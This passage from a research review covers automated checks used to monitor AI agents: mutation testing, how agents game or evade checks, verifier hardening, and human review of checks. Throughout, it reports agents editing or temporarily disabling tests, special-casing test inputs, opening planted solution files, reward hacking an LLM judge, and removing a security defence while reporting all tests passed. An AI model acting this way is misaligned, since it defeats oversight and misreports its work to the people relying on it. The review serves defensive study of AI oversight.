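The simplest remedy is to run the check on a known correct solution. Any one of the benchmark's valid solutions would have exposed the error in each of those 76 checks, and a varied set would have exposed the errors in the other 23. The solution should come from someone other than the check's author, since the Django agent's own example passed its check. Yin and colleagues suggest varying whatever the task leaves open, such as which file a fix edits, but they haven't tested whether agents that do this write better checks.

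Listing every acceptable answer in advance is hard. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) reports a manual review of the test scripts in a version of the desktop benchmark OSWorld. Two annotators found 37 and 35 false rejections, respectively, and no false acceptances. In one task, the agent had to name a photograph after the mountain it shows. The script rejected the agent's choice, "Mount Huashan.jpg", but accepted names such as "Mount Hua.jpg" and "Huashan Mountain.jpg".

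Valid solutions can also help catch repairs that make a check too strict. *What Makes Good Data for Training Coding Agents?* (2026) added tests to catch wrong software fixes that had passed the old ones, but kept a new test only if the reference fix and every other fix not judged wrong passed it. *EngiWorld* (2026) applies a similar standard to engineering tasks. In its audit, the checks accepted all 85 alternative solutions and rejected empty submissions. Reviewers had already repaired the checks, so these results don't show how many errors the first versions had.

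### Mutation testing

Mutation testing takes a correct result, introduces one deliberate error, and runs the checks again. If every check still passes, a requirement may be missing. For the invoice job, it gives these results:

| Change to a correct final state | `invoices_archived` | `total_recorded` | `total_emailed` |
|---|---|---|---|
| Move one July invoice back to the old folder | Fails | Fails | Passes |
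| Move one August invoice into the archive | Passes | Fails | Passes |
| Do the same, and add it to the stored and emailed totals | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Change the figure in the email | Passes | Passes | Fails |
| Send the email twice | Passes | Passes | Passes |

Like the August invoice, the duplicate email passes every check. Some changes that pass are harmless, such as an extra space in the message, so someone has to judge each one.

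Harmless changes are also useful tests because the checks should pass them. Rewriting the total as 12,480.50 would expose the false rejection caused by the comma. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) describes both kinds of test for checkers of mathematical answers, including contradictory answers that should fail and equivalent fractions that should pass. A similar audit in *Self-Supervised Scaling of Terminal Environments for Scientific Domains* (2026) found 9 wrong verdicts in 1,200. Six were false rejections, all involving the same geometric shape with its surface divided up differently.

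Mutation testing can also show how much a set of subgoal checks misses. *Latent Failure, Distant Repair* (2026) applies it to long jobs across several desktop applications. Checks on intermediate steps caught 4,711 of the deliberate errors, and final checks caught 823. Comparing the outcome with a known correct one caught another 6,394, more than both sets of checks together. All three methods missed a further 5,929, though some of these may have been harmless.

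Sion and April used mutation testing as part of a larger procedure. A verifier first wrote tests from the specification alone, then read the program and added tests for deliberate errors that the first set had missed. Averaged over five runs, it detected 95.4 percent of 46 planted faults, compared with 85.1 percent for the builder's own tests. Most of the improvement came from reading the specification afresh. The first stage alone made 27 detections, the second alone made 7, and both made the other 186. A verifier from another company detected only 85.1 percent, but it may have been a weaker model.

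The software that ran the tests in their experiment also had a bug. It called every test without arguments, so tests that needed arguments crashed, and it recorded the crashes as failures. This accounted for 282 of the 323 tests that had seemed to be wrong. The software should have recorded these results as "unknown", as should Terminal-Bench's parser when it recorded tests that never ran as passes.

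Mutation testing has to start from a correct result. *Do Coverage and Mutation Scores of LLM-Generated Test Suites Correlate with Their Effectiveness?* (2026) finds that the share of deliberate errors a set of tests catches can indicate how well it catches real bugs, if the original code can be assumed free of bugs. If the original is wrong, the tests may accept its faults as correct behavior. *On the Risks of using LLM-Generated Tests for Regression Testing* (2026) cites earlier research in which tests that models wrote from faulty code detected about 14 percent of faults, down from 25 percent.

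### Passing and failing examples from the author

A designer can also require whoever writes a check to supply examples with it. Zhou, Levine and colleagues (2025) did this in *Self-Challenging Language Model Agents* for a model that invents its own training tasks. The model explores a set of tools, then writes an instruction, a function that checks the result, one solution and three failure cases that come close to succeeding. The system keeps the task only if, when run, the solution passes the check and all three failure cases fail it.

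Few tasks survived. With the small model Llama 3.1 8B, these were the shares that remained under each rule:

| Rule | Tasks kept |
|---|---|
| The check runs without crashing | 47.7% |
| The solution also passes | 9.5% |
| The three failure cases also fail | 5.2% |

One of the researchers then read 50 runs for each version in a simulated shop. Requiring a solution removed many impossible tasks, such as returning an order that doesn't exist, which reduced false rejections. But it increased false acceptances, because a check that accepts anything will accept its author's solution. Suppose 2 of 100 checks accept anything, and 8 of the others accept their author's solution. Requiring a solution keeps only those 10, so the share that accept anything rises from 2 to 20 percent.

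Requiring the failure cases removed all the false acceptances in the sample. Many false rejections remained, mostly because the instruction left out something the agent needed. For example, "Help me return one of my latest orders" doesn't specify which order, but the check accepts only one. The model that wrote the check passed it because its own solution used the intended order.

This filter suits training better than runtime monitoring. A training system can discard 95 of every 100 tasks and generate more, but an office agent can't discard the user's request. If the examples rule out every check for a subgoal, the monitor should return "unknown" and leave that subgoal for a person to review.

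## Checks that the agent games

An agent games a check when it does something to make the check pass instead of doing the work. This is different from a gap in the monitor, which lets bad work through even when the agent never notices the gap.

### What counts as gaming

An agent games a check when three conditions hold:

1. The check passes.
2. The agent hasn't reached the subgoal.
3. What the agent did makes sense as a way to pass the check, but not as a way to reach the subgoal.

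A useful test for the third condition is whether the action would have had any point if the check didn't exist. An agent that archives an August invoice by mistake was still trying to archive the right files, so this is an honest error. If the agent reaches the subgoal in a way the designer didn't foresee, the second condition isn't met and the solution is legitimate.

The definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, and neither does the definition of cheating used by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* applies the term to actions that break a task's rules or go outside its scope, so it also covers failed attempts and forbidden methods that reach the goal.

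An agent that tries to game a check can also end up doing the work correctly. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) asked Claude Sonnet 5.5 for software fixes that were wrong but would pass the tests. When the prompt didn't show the correct fix, 28 of the 91 patches that passed were the correct fix.

### Three invoice cases

Suppose the file for one July invoice is damaged, so the agent can't read the amount. The agent replaces it with a blank invoice that has the same name and an amount of zero. `invoices_archived` compares only names, and `total_recorded` adds the zero, so both pass. This is gaming because swapping the file doesn't help Dana and makes sense only as a way to get past the checks.

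In another run, the agent finds the July total in the accounts ledger and copies it into `total.txt` without adding anything up. If the ledger is right, so is the total, and the solution is legitimate unless Dana wanted an independent check on the ledger. In that case, copying defeats the purpose, but the agent made an honest error if nobody told it what the total was for.

In the last case, the agent writes its own check, which tests only that `total.txt` contains a number. The agent may still add up the invoices correctly, so a weak check alone isn't gaming. But if the agent can't read the damaged file, writes 0 anyway and reports the subgoal as reached, it has gamed the check. If it also weakened a stricter check after a failure, that was part of the gaming. The final files can be identical whether the agent chose the weak check before or after it ran into trouble, so only the trace shows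 which happened.

### Tasks that no honest agent can pass

Deciding such cases one at a time is slow. Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) avoided this in *ImpossibleBench* by changing the tests of existing programming tasks so that no correct program could pass them. The one-off version changes one expected value, so a test might require 5 where the task description implies 4. The conflicting version adds a test that contradicts an existing one. They told the agents to follow the description, so every pass counted as cheating.

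OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 76 percent of the one-off tasks based on SWE-bench, which require fixing real software with many files. It passed only 2.9 percent of those based on LiveCodeBench, which require writing a single function. Some agents edited the tests, others wrote code that recognized the tested input, and a few changed what counted as equal.

Three papers have since tested newer models on tasks of this kind: *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Roth, Bercovich and Efroni, 2026), *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) and *Truthgate* (Ghosh, 2026).

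| Source | Model | Tasks | Impossible tasks passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Roth and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Kimi K3, GLM-5.2 | ImpossibleBench, 100 samples each | 78–100% |
| Biyani and Dvijotham | GPT-5.6 Sol | SWE-bench, altered tests | 81% |
| Ghosh | Claude Sonnet 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 43% |
| Ghosh | Claude Opus 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 5.6% |
| Ghosh | Claude Haiku 5.5 | LiveCodeBench, one-off | 3.3% |

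How often a model games its tests depends heavily on the instructions. On the conflicting LiveCodeBench tasks, switching to the strictest prompt, which told the model to stop and explain any flawed test, cut GPT-5's rate from 92 percent to 1 percent. On the conflicting SWE-bench tasks, giving the model the option to hand the problem to a person cut GPT-5's rate from 54 percent to 9 percent but lowered Claude Opus 4.1's much less.

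Ghosh got a similar effect by adding a single sentence. Claude Sonnet 5.5 cheated on 22 of 60 tasks without an added sentence. Adding "This session is recorded." reduced that to 6, and adding "Do not special-case tests to make them pass." reduced it to 1. The model's success on 30 unaltered tasks barely changed, though 30 tasks are too few to rule out a modest loss.

*It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) left out 54 of the benchmark's 348 one-off SWE-bench tasks and 66 of its 348 conflicting ones because the alteration had broken the test file, for example by stopping it from compiling. The scoring does not make enough allowance for agents that edit such a file to repair it.

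### When the agent can see the check

An agent that can read a check can aim for exactly what the check tests. When Zhong and colleagues hid the tests from the agents, cheating fell to nearly zero, which is the best evidence that this matters. But the agents also solved fewer of the original tasks, which were possible to solve, because they had relied on the tests to learn what the software should do.

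The timing of the cheating in Ghosh's runs also suggests that the agents mostly read the impossible test and wrote code to fit it, without first getting stuck. Of 55 cheats, 16 were in the agent's first version of the program, before it had run any test. The number of failed test runs in a row predicted cheating no better than chance.

Designers can show the agent some conditions and hold others back. Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues (2026), in *SpecBench*, did this with 30 large programming tasks, from a small data parser to an operating system kernel. The visible tests check one feature at a time. The held-out tests combine those features, as real users would, and require nothing that the description doesn't. For a database, the visible tests might check joining tables and grouping rows separately, while a held-out test does both in one query. The measure is

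gap = share of visible tests passed − share of held-out tests passed

Nearly every agent passed nearly every visible test, but Claude Code's gap was roughly 43 to 48 points under all three search methods tested. The gap grew with the size of the program. The worst gap was 21 points on tasks whose reference solution had under 10,000 lines and 100 points on those with more than 25,000. The abstract gives a rise of 28 points for every tenfold increase in size, but the body gives 27 and applies it to the 90th percentile of runs. Size explains only about a fifth of the variation (*R*² = 0.21).

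Zhao and colleagues call this the reward hacking gap, but it measures more than gaming. One agent clearly gamed the tests by submitting a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs as its compiler. Others built features that worked alone but didn't share data properly, which may only mean that they failed at a hard problem. Stronger models had smaller gaps, as we would expect if incompetence caused much of the gap.

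Held-out conditions catch both, so a user who only wants working software may not need to tell them apart. These conditions are harder to keep secret in a runtime monitor than in a benchmark. A monitor that explains each failure to the agent, as VeriMAP's does, reveals a little of the held-out condition with every retry.

### Planted shortcuts

Another way to measure what agents do with a visible check is to leave the answer where they can find it. In May, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026, *Hack-Verifiable Environments*) gave agents playing 21 text games a simulated file system containing shortcuts, such as the solution to a puzzle or a bug in the game's code, and software recorded each use. Across 12 models, agents used at least one shortcut in an average of 17.2 percent of runs. GPT-5.4 had the lowest rate, 8.5 percent, and Grok 4.1 Fast the highest, 28.5 percent.

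Most models took more shortcuts in harder games. In a smaller experiment with word games in runs of ten, a model that had used the shortcut once almost always used it again. Forbidding shortcuts reduced their use but did not end it, and telling the model that its existence depended on winning made little difference.

The August study, *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench*, moved the method to 89 command-line tasks. Each had a folder containing the reference solution and the tests, with a note saying not to explore it. The researchers varied what the prompt said about the folder. These are the shares of runs in which the agent opened the planted files:

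| Instruction in the prompt | GPT-5.6 Sol | Claude Opus 5 | Kimi K3 | GLM-5.2 | Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 34.5% | 30.7% | 22.7% | 44.9% | 47.7% |
| Avoid unintended solutions | 15.9% | 17.4% | 11.8% | 25.0% | 59.8% |
| Avoid using leaked information | 5.7% | 2.3% | 2.3% | 5.7% | 52.3% |
| Don't access solutions or tests | 0% | 1.1% | 0% | 3.4% | 7.0% |
| Don't read this folder | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4.5% | 16.3% |

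The second row is the most realistic, because a designer who knew about the leak would close it. A general warning roughly halved the rate for four of the models and didn't help with Gemini. Precise bans worked better, but models may interpret them narrowly. In one run, GLM-5.2 was told not to read the folder's contents and reasoned that it could still run the files.

These rates can understate gaming, since the software detects only planted shortcuts. They can also overstate it, because an agent that opens the solution may still hand in correct work. Whether opening the solution defeats the check depends on what the check was for, as with the copied ledger total. The order of the models also changes from one benchmark to the next, so no single "gaming rate" describes a model. Of the four models that took both tests, GLM-5.2 opened the planted files most often but cheated least on ImpossibleBench.

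### When the agent can alter what the check reads

In the 2025 ImpossibleBench results on conflicting SWE-bench tasks, the Claude models and Qwen3-Coder did more than 79 percent of their cheating by editing the tests. Making the tests read-only prevented these edits and preserved most of the benefit of letting the agent see the tests, but an agent could still write code that recognizes a test.

Comparing files at the end of a run can miss an edit that the agent has already undone. In three of Ghosh's runs, Claude Sonnet 5.5 disabled the impossible test, ran the test file, and restored the test in the next call. The change appeared only in the log of tool calls, which the agent couldn't alter. Ghosh's fixed rules for reading the log caught only 27 of 55 cheats, because most of the cheats were ordinary-looking code. An LLM judge that read the same log caught all 55.

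Thaman (2026), in *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, found that simple protections of the environment cut the rate of exploits by 5.7 percentage points, a relative reduction of 87.7 percent. The agents completed as many tasks as before.

*Multi-step SWE* (Zeng, Liu and Lin, 2026) describes a benchmark of long programming jobs whose designers attacked their own checks. In one early version, a submission could overwrite its own score. The checker now sends the score through a channel that the agent can't write to, and runs on a copy of the work in a separate container.

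They also had to change what some checks read. In jobs that move an old web application to a newer framework, the configuration file may not match the version that is running, so the benchmark starts the application and queries its version. A setting could also silence warnings about outdated code, so the checker captures them inside the running program. For the invoice job, the equivalent is to query the mail server for what it delivered instead of reading a log file in a folder the agent can edit.

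The paper reports that each of these attacks worked before the fix and that the new checks block them, but it does not report how much gaming the fixes prevent. The agent also writes the program being tested, and that program can behave differently under test. In one attack, a function stored its answers to repeated inputs and appeared to achieve a 194-fold speedup, while a legitimate reference solution achieved a 38-fold speedup. The designers now change the inputs on every timed call.

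### When the agent writes the check

There is plenty of evidence that agents' own checks pass bad work, but much less evidence that agents write them to do so. In one task from *Scientific Coding with Large Language Models*, GPT-5.6 Luna wrote a test whose tolerance was larger than the movement it was meant to measure, so an answer of zero would have passed. The program passed that test but failed all six of the benchmark's checks. *A Study of the Reliability of Agentic AI-Generated Programs* (2026) describes a large program that passed every test its agents had written but could at first build little beyond a simple C program.

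Zeng, Liu and Lin found the same pattern in nine current models. Steps that an agent reported as complete, without naming any problems, still failed 57 percent of the time, compared with 65 percent of all steps. In one run, Qwen 3.8 Max was misled by a test it had written. The test expected a mail command's arguments in the wrong order, so the agent reversed them, against the standard in its own workspace, although it had nothing to gain by doing so.

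When a model is rewarded for meeting conditions it wrote itself, it gains an incentive to write weak ones. *SpecRL* (2026) trains models to write formal specifications of programs, and a specification that requires nothing is easy to prove. The paper notes that an empty specification can score higher than a serious attempt whose proof fails, so it gives empty specifications no reward. That rule catches only obviously empty specifications and would miss one that merely requires a nonnegative total.

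A stricter response is to give the agent no control over the success condition. *Verifier-Grounded Agentic RL for Provably Correct Code* (2026) fixes the specification before the model starts and audits it separately. For office work, someone else could write the checks from the request alone and lock them before the agent begins. In Sion and April's experiment, a separate verifier caught more of the planted faults than the builder's own tests did. Locking the checks stops the agent from weakening them, but it also keeps any unintentional mistakes in place.

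### When training rewards a pass

A model can game a check without seeing it if training has already taught it what passes. Thaman's comparison supports this, though it covers only two models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which was trained with reinforcement learning, used exploits in 13.9 percent of cases, while the other model did so in 0.6 percent.

Experiments that track training give more direct evidence. In *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026), a model received rewards for programs that met a formal condition. One condition required only that the answer not be negative, and the model soon produced short, repetitive programs, including some that returned the same constant for every input.

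An agent can learn the same habit from existing training data. Rajan examined 873 attempts from a set used to train a coding agent. All of them had passed their tests with code that differed from the reference fix, but a model reviewer judged 6.9 percent to be wrong. One of these wrong fixes contained a special case for the exact value that the test checked.

Froger, Andrews and colleagues (2026) report a clear case of an agent gaming an LLM judge in *Gaia2*, a benchmark from Meta in which agents use simulated phone apps. The verifier compares each change the agent makes with a reference solution. It requires exact matches for items such as email identifiers and uses an LLM judge to decide whether free text is equivalent.

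When the researchers used an early version of this verifier to reward an agent in training, the agent learned to exploit tasks that require only an answer to the user by filling its message with increasingly complicated code. The judge accepted the published example even though it contains no useful information. The researchers then added a second check that judges the message's style without reference to the task, which stopped the exploit in later training runs.

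On 450 human-labeled runs, 99 percent of the runs the verifier accepted were correct, compared with 53 percent for an LLM judge given all the criteria at once. But those runs came from agents that hadn't trained against the verifier, so we can't use the 99 percent figure to predict how accurate it will be once an agent has thousands of attempts to find a mistake in it. Similarly, the style check blocks only the one exploit that the researchers noticed.

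Training can also reduce gaming. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) measures how often models broke the rules on SWE-bench Pro tasks they had apparently passed. The rate was 73 percent for Claude Fable 5 and 11 percent for Fable 5.1. Among OpenAI's models, it was 68 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero in 96 tasks for GPT-6 Astra. These figures come from one benchmark with fairly small samples, but they fit AISI's finding that attempted cheating doesn't consistently rise or fall with a model's capability. AISI attributes this to differences in training.

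### Hardening checks automatically

Since designers can't think of every exploit, several groups now have models search for them. Zeng, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments*, begin by moving the check to a separate environment that receives only the agent's output. Then they run a loop:

1. A "hacker" model reads the check's code and tries to pass without doing the task.
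2. A "fixer" model repairs whatever let it through.
3. The system tests the repair. A reviewer must approve it, known correct solutions must still pass, and a new agent must be able to complete the task honestly.
4. The hacker attacks the repaired check.

The hacker and fixer for the main experiment were GPT-5.6 Luna, a weaker model than those used for the final test. This table shows the results on 102 command-line tasks when Claude Opus 5 tried either to do the work or to cheat:

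| State of the check | Honest attempts that pass | Attacks that succeed, no help | Attacks that succeed, with published exploits | Attacks that succeed, with the check's code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 93.1% | 69.9% | 95.4% | 99.3% |
| Separated from the agent | 94.4% | 30.1% | 18.3% | 96.1% |
| After the loop | 91.2% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 63.1% |

Separation alone defeated most of the published exploits. It hardly affected an attacker that could read the check, and even after the loop, that attacker succeeded more than half the time, so a hardened check still needs to stay hidden. The researchers told Opus 5 to cheat, so the attack rates are much higher than a normal user would see.

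Repeated attacks helped. When the fixer instead made one repair from a batch of up to 15 successful attacks, the success rate for attackers with the code fell only to 72.5 percent. Results also vary between sets of tasks. An earlier loop in *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops* (2026) cut successful attacks from 62 percent to zero on KernelBench, but only from 50 to 39 percent on Terminal Bench.

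Testing each repair in step 3 is essential. Rajan found that 61.9 percent of the tests a model wrote to block bad fixes also rejected the correct fix. Zeng and colleagues mostly avoided this problem, but they selected tasks that Luna could solve and that had known correct solutions. When a planner has just written a check for one office job, it has no known correct solution and no evidence that a model can do the job. Running this kind of loop may also cost more than the job.

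### Proving that a task can't be done

When a request and a check conflict, an agent can satisfy only one of them. In one run that Biyani and Dvijotham describe, the task required the agent to keep a defense against hijacked login sessions, but an altered test required the opposite. The agent removed the defense and reported that all tests passed.

SpecGuard looks for conflicts between the request and the tests before the agent starts. A model reads the request and the existing code, but not the tests, and writes the intended behavior as a program in Lean, a language for machine-checked proofs. In a separate step, the model translates the tests into Lean. Lean then checks whether the intended behavior fails any test. If it does, every program with that behavior must fail too, and the user gets a proof of the conflict.

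The best detection rate, with Claude Fable 5, was 72.8 percent of altered SWE-bench tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol produced the most proofs, covering 51.1 percent. The fairest comparison is between SpecGuard and an LLM judge when both use Sol:

| Result | SpecGuard | LLM judge |
|---|---|---|
| Conflicts detected | 57.0% | 60.2% |
| Conflicts wrongly cleared | 8.1% | 39.8% |
| No conclusion on a conflicted task | 34.9% | 0% |
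| Unaltered tasks wrongly flagged | 6.0% | 2.3% |

SpecGuard wrongly cleared far fewer conflicting tasks than the judge because it could return "unknown", but it didn't find more conflicts. Most of its detections came with a proof. Its false alarms matter if conflicts are rare. If 5 tasks in 100 had a conflict, SpecGuard would flag about three of them and about six of the other 95.

The proof covers only the two translations, and either can misstate the original. In a manual audit, 52 of 60 proofs rested on faithful translations. The method also works only for behavior that someone can write as inputs and outputs, which excludes much office work. Of 22 real conflicts from public software projects, it reported nine and proved eight.

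SpecGuard can't detect a check that is merely too weak. The request to archive and add up the July invoices is consistent with all three invoice checks, so there is no conflict to prove. The agent can still replace a damaged invoice with a blank one.

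## What a person can learn from the monitors

Somebody in accounts who read the three invoice checks might notice that none of them compares an archived file with the original, so a blank invoice would pass. The case for showing monitors to people is that such a reader can oversee an agent without following everything it does. It rests on five premises:

1. The conditions are shorter to read than the trace.
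2. A reader can tell whether they capture what the user wanted.
3. The verdicts match the facts.
4. Whatever happens between checks is harmless, or another check covers it.
5. The reader can act in time.

AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows. This makes checks on outcomes more valuable to a person who would otherwise follow the agent's written reasoning, because a folder listing shows the same files whatever the model wrote.

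### How much there is to read

If there are 14 invoices from July, the trace of the invoice job has about 31 tool calls: a listing, 14 moves, 14 file reads, a stored total and an email. The three checks are nine lines of Python. The difference in length would be much larger for a coding job that runs for hours.

The nine lines are short partly because they call other functions, such as `amount`, which the reader also has to read or trust. Some plans come with many checks, as VeriMAP's did for BigCodeBench, and reading the program may then be quicker than reading the checks.

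Monitors save a reviewer the most time when a job repeats. The reviewer can read the invoice checks once and run them every month, but if the planner writes new conditions for every request, they have to read new ones each time.

### Whether readers recognize a wrong condition

Short conditions can still be hard to judge. Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested this in *STL* using signal temporal logic, which adds time limits and numerical quantities to operators such as "always" and "eventually". They showed 62 people the starting position in a simple game of capture the flag and a specification that limited how one team could move. Participants had to decide whether every plan that met the specification would win, whether it allowed a loss, or whether no plan could meet it.

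Participants were right 45 percent of the time. A person guessing at random would have scored 33 percent, but half of the specifications were valid, so a person who always answered "valid" would have scored about 50 percent. Participants tended to approve specifications, and when a specification allowed a loss, they were wrong more often than right.

Neither translating the formulas into English nor drawing them as decision trees improved accuracy. The 13 participants who knew formal methods tended to score higher, but they were as confident when wrong as when right. Siu and colleagues also reviewed 25 papers that describe such specifications as interpretable, and none had tested the claim on people other than the authors.

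In a follow-up also called *STL*, Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024) tried to help readers by making them work through examples. The 55 participants had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Some of them had to draw three routes that met the specification and won before they could answer "valid", or one that met it and lost before they could answer "invalid".

Accuracy was 65 percent overall, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The groups that drew routes scored 66 and 67 percent, and the group that didn't scored 62 percent, a difference that could be due to chance. Drawing also roughly doubled the time taken. It may not have helped more because three winning routes don't rule out a losing one. This study found no significant bias toward approval.

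The question in both experiments was about every plan a specification allows, which is harder to answer than whether `invoices_archived` describes the right files. *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions* (Kaufman, Murali and colleagues, 2026) reports a study of a task closer to judging monitor functions. The study gave 86 Python programmers short functions, each with a description and an assertion that a language model had written about the function's output. Half of the assertions were incorrect, meaning they would reject at least one correct output.

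The programmers recognized 74 percent of the correct assertions but only 49 percent of the incorrect ones, with about the same confidence. For example, one function returns the items that two lists share, without repeats. The incorrect assertion for it kept repeats from the first list, so it would reject a correct answer whenever that list contained a shared item twice. Only 10 percent of the programmers who saw this assertion caught the error, while 92 percent of those who saw the correct one approved it.

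English explanations didn't improve accuracy overall. When an explanation left out part of the assertion, readers were more confident than with no explanation and less accurate than with an exact one. Programming experience made no detectable difference.

Suppose 20 of 100 checks are wrong and a reader is as accurate as these programmers. The reader approves about 59 of the 80 good checks and 10 of the 20 bad ones. About 15 percent of the approved checks are then wrong, down from 20 percent before review, but the reader has also rejected about 21 good ones. The starting share of wrong checks can be much higher than 20 percent. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

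An expert with a fixed procedure can do better. *AuXSpec* (2026) describes a review of 300 programming problems with formal specifications in Lean. One of the researchers, who had experience with Lean, compared each part of every specification with the problem's description, using a set question for each part. Of the 14 specification errors the team found, 9 came from this review alone. Machine-checked proofs had missed those nine because they showed only that a runnable check agreed with the formal statement, which was itself wrong. The count doesn't include errors that both the reviewer and the proofs missed.

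Asking people an easier question may also help. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (Dai, Liu and colleagues, 2026), a model writes each specification in two formal languages, which differ enough that it is less likely to make the same mistake in both. The system accepts a specification only if a solver proves the two versions equivalent. Compared with the best alternative, this raised the share of accepted specifications that were correct by 12.0 percent on one set of programming tasks and 42.9 percent on another.

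Disagreement between the versions can also reveal an ambiguous request. For the invoices, one version might select files by the date in their names and the other by the date of payment. Dana could say whether a July invoice paid in August belongs in the archive without reading either formula.

### VeriPlan's user study

*VeriPlan* (Lee, Porfirio and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that turns a user's request into temporal rules, translates each rule back into English, and asks the user to confirm or correct it. The user then sets how strictly each rule applies, and a model checker tests GPT-4's plan against the rules.

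Twelve people used the full system and three reduced versions for tasks such as scheduling a week or cooking for guests with different diets. They rated the full system higher than GPT-4 alone on output quality, usefulness and satisfaction. Their ratings for ease of use did not differ significantly.

These are ratings, so they don't show whether the plans were better or how many wrong rules the participants confirmed. The interviews give some evidence that people notice wrong rules about their own plans. When Lee and colleagues removed the step for confirming and correcting rules, five participants gave up after one or two attempts because the system had misunderstood their requirements.

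Subtler errors are easier to miss, and one of the paper's example formulas contains one. In English, the rule says that a robot keeps cleaning until it finishes or its battery runs out. The formula says that it keeps cleaning until it finishes or its battery is *not* dead, so a robot with a charged battery could stop at once. A user might not notice the error, because users see an English version written by a language model, which could easily give the intended rule instead of what the formula says. Researchers on other projects have made similar mistakes, including the misstated rules that Soteria's team corrected during its audit.

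### What a passing check does to the reader

Even a reader who fully understands a condition still depends on its verdict, which may be wrong. A wrong rejection at least prompts somebody to investigate, but a reader who sees a wrong pass has a reason to stop checking.

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied this with 36 people who supervised a coding agent through six short Python tasks. The agent's code was correct in two tasks. In two others it was wrong and failed the automatic checks, and a comment pointed out the problem. In the last two it was wrong but passed the checks. The researchers had told participants that the checks covered only basic functionality.

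Participants found and fixed the error in 28 of the 71 cases where wrong code had passed. In 34 of the 43 cases they missed, they rated their confidence that the code met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they caught the error and 5.8 minutes where they missed it.

The catch rate rose from 28 percent in the first round to 51 percent in the second. Participants saw their first-round results before starting the second, so feedback or practice may have helped. Better programmers caught more errors, but people with more experience of AI agents did not. Every task had automatic checks, so the study can't show how many errors people would have caught without the reassurance of a passing check.

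### What happens between the checks

A reader who sees the plan and a pass for each subgoal may assume the agent followed the plan. In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in September with three open-weight models. Each model wrote a plan, which the researchers gave to an ordinary agent loop running the same model. A program then matched the plan's steps to the agent's actions. A run counted as following the plan only if every step the program could score appeared in the declared order, though the agent could take extra actions in between.

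The table gives the lowest and highest results among the three models, as percentages of runs that followed the plan:

| Benchmark | All plans | Plans of 4–5 steps | Plans of more than 10 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| ALFWorld (household tasks) | 22–27% | 37–50% | 0% |
| Mind2Web (websites) | 28–45% | 25–39% | 4–11% |
| SWE-bench (software fixes) | 12–25% | 13–26% | 0–4% |
| WebArena (websites) | 42–68% | 59–69% | 5–33% |

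Agents followed long plans less often than shorter ones on every benchmark, though long plans were rare in some of these groups. The abstract's range for three of the benchmarks, 22 to 45 percent, is narrower and excludes the lowest SWE-bench result.

An agent that departs from its plan hasn't necessarily made a mistake. It might add up the invoices before archiving them instead of after, and do the job correctly. The checks on the invoices would still pass because they test results. But the plan would then mislead the reader about what the agent did, and nobody wrote conditions for the actions it took instead.

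A plan is a better guide when software enforces it. Oota and colleagues also built executors that control the order of the work, and success rates rose from 48 to 92 percent on ALFWorld and from 36 to 44 percent on SWE-bench. Keeping to the plan may not explain all of the improvement, because one executor tries several plans and keeps the best result.

Checks on the trace can cover some of what happens between subgoals. *An Approach to Checking Correctness for Agentic Systems* (2025) presents a notation for the expected order of tool calls and tests it on a demonstration from Google with three agents. One handles weather questions, one says hello and one says goodbye. A rule for the greeting looks like this:

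```python
xferToGreeting >> sayHello + xferToWeather
```

The monitor checks that if control passes to the greeting agent, the next tool call must be a greeting and the one after that must return control to the weather agent. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet ran all three agents, the monitor flagged none of the ten runs. When the small model Llama 3.2 ran the greeting and farewell agents, it flagged three of ten.

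In the published failure, the greeting agent said hello, then transferred control to itself and told the user it had no access to current weather. When the user asked about New York, control went back to the weather agent, which answered correctly. A check on that last answer would have passed, so only the trace rule revealed the faulty handover.

The experiment is tiny, and the rules are strict. A harmless extra tool call between the greeting and the return would also violate this rule. Developers have to write the rules by hand, and the rules can't detect errors in what the agents say. The notation could express "the agent stores the total before it emails Dana", but not whether the email makes sense.

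### Alert load and habitual approval

An alert is useful only if someone can still respond, so the reader has to see the problem before the agent takes an irreversible action, as with RefineAct's confirmation request before a transfer.

People can be effective at supervising an agent. In *Dark Patterns Meet GUI Agents*, a 2025 study of manipulative web pages, participants who supervised a screen-operating agent were less likely to fall for the manipulation in 14 of 16 tasks. They often stopped the agent as soon as it did something unexpected. But they paid less attention to the rest of the page. Eight described switching between the agent's written plan and its actions, and often missing actions because the screen changed too fast.

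The number of alerts also matters. Suppose an office runs 200 jobs a day with five checks each, and each check wrongly rejects 3 percent of correct work. That produces about 30 false alarms a day. If the checks also catch four real errors, 30 of the 34 alerts are false, and reviewing those 30 at five minutes each takes two and a half hours. Adding checks to close the gaps between subgoals increases this workload.

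A reader in that position may start approving everything. For *Let the Agent Do It?*, Salerno, Gao and colleagues (2026) interviewed 18 software practitioners about agents' permission requests and surveyed another 115. How closely people examined a request depended on trust, time pressure, the importance of the task and the possible consequences. The researchers warn that repeated approval may reflect fatigue, so software shouldn't treat it as a lasting preference.

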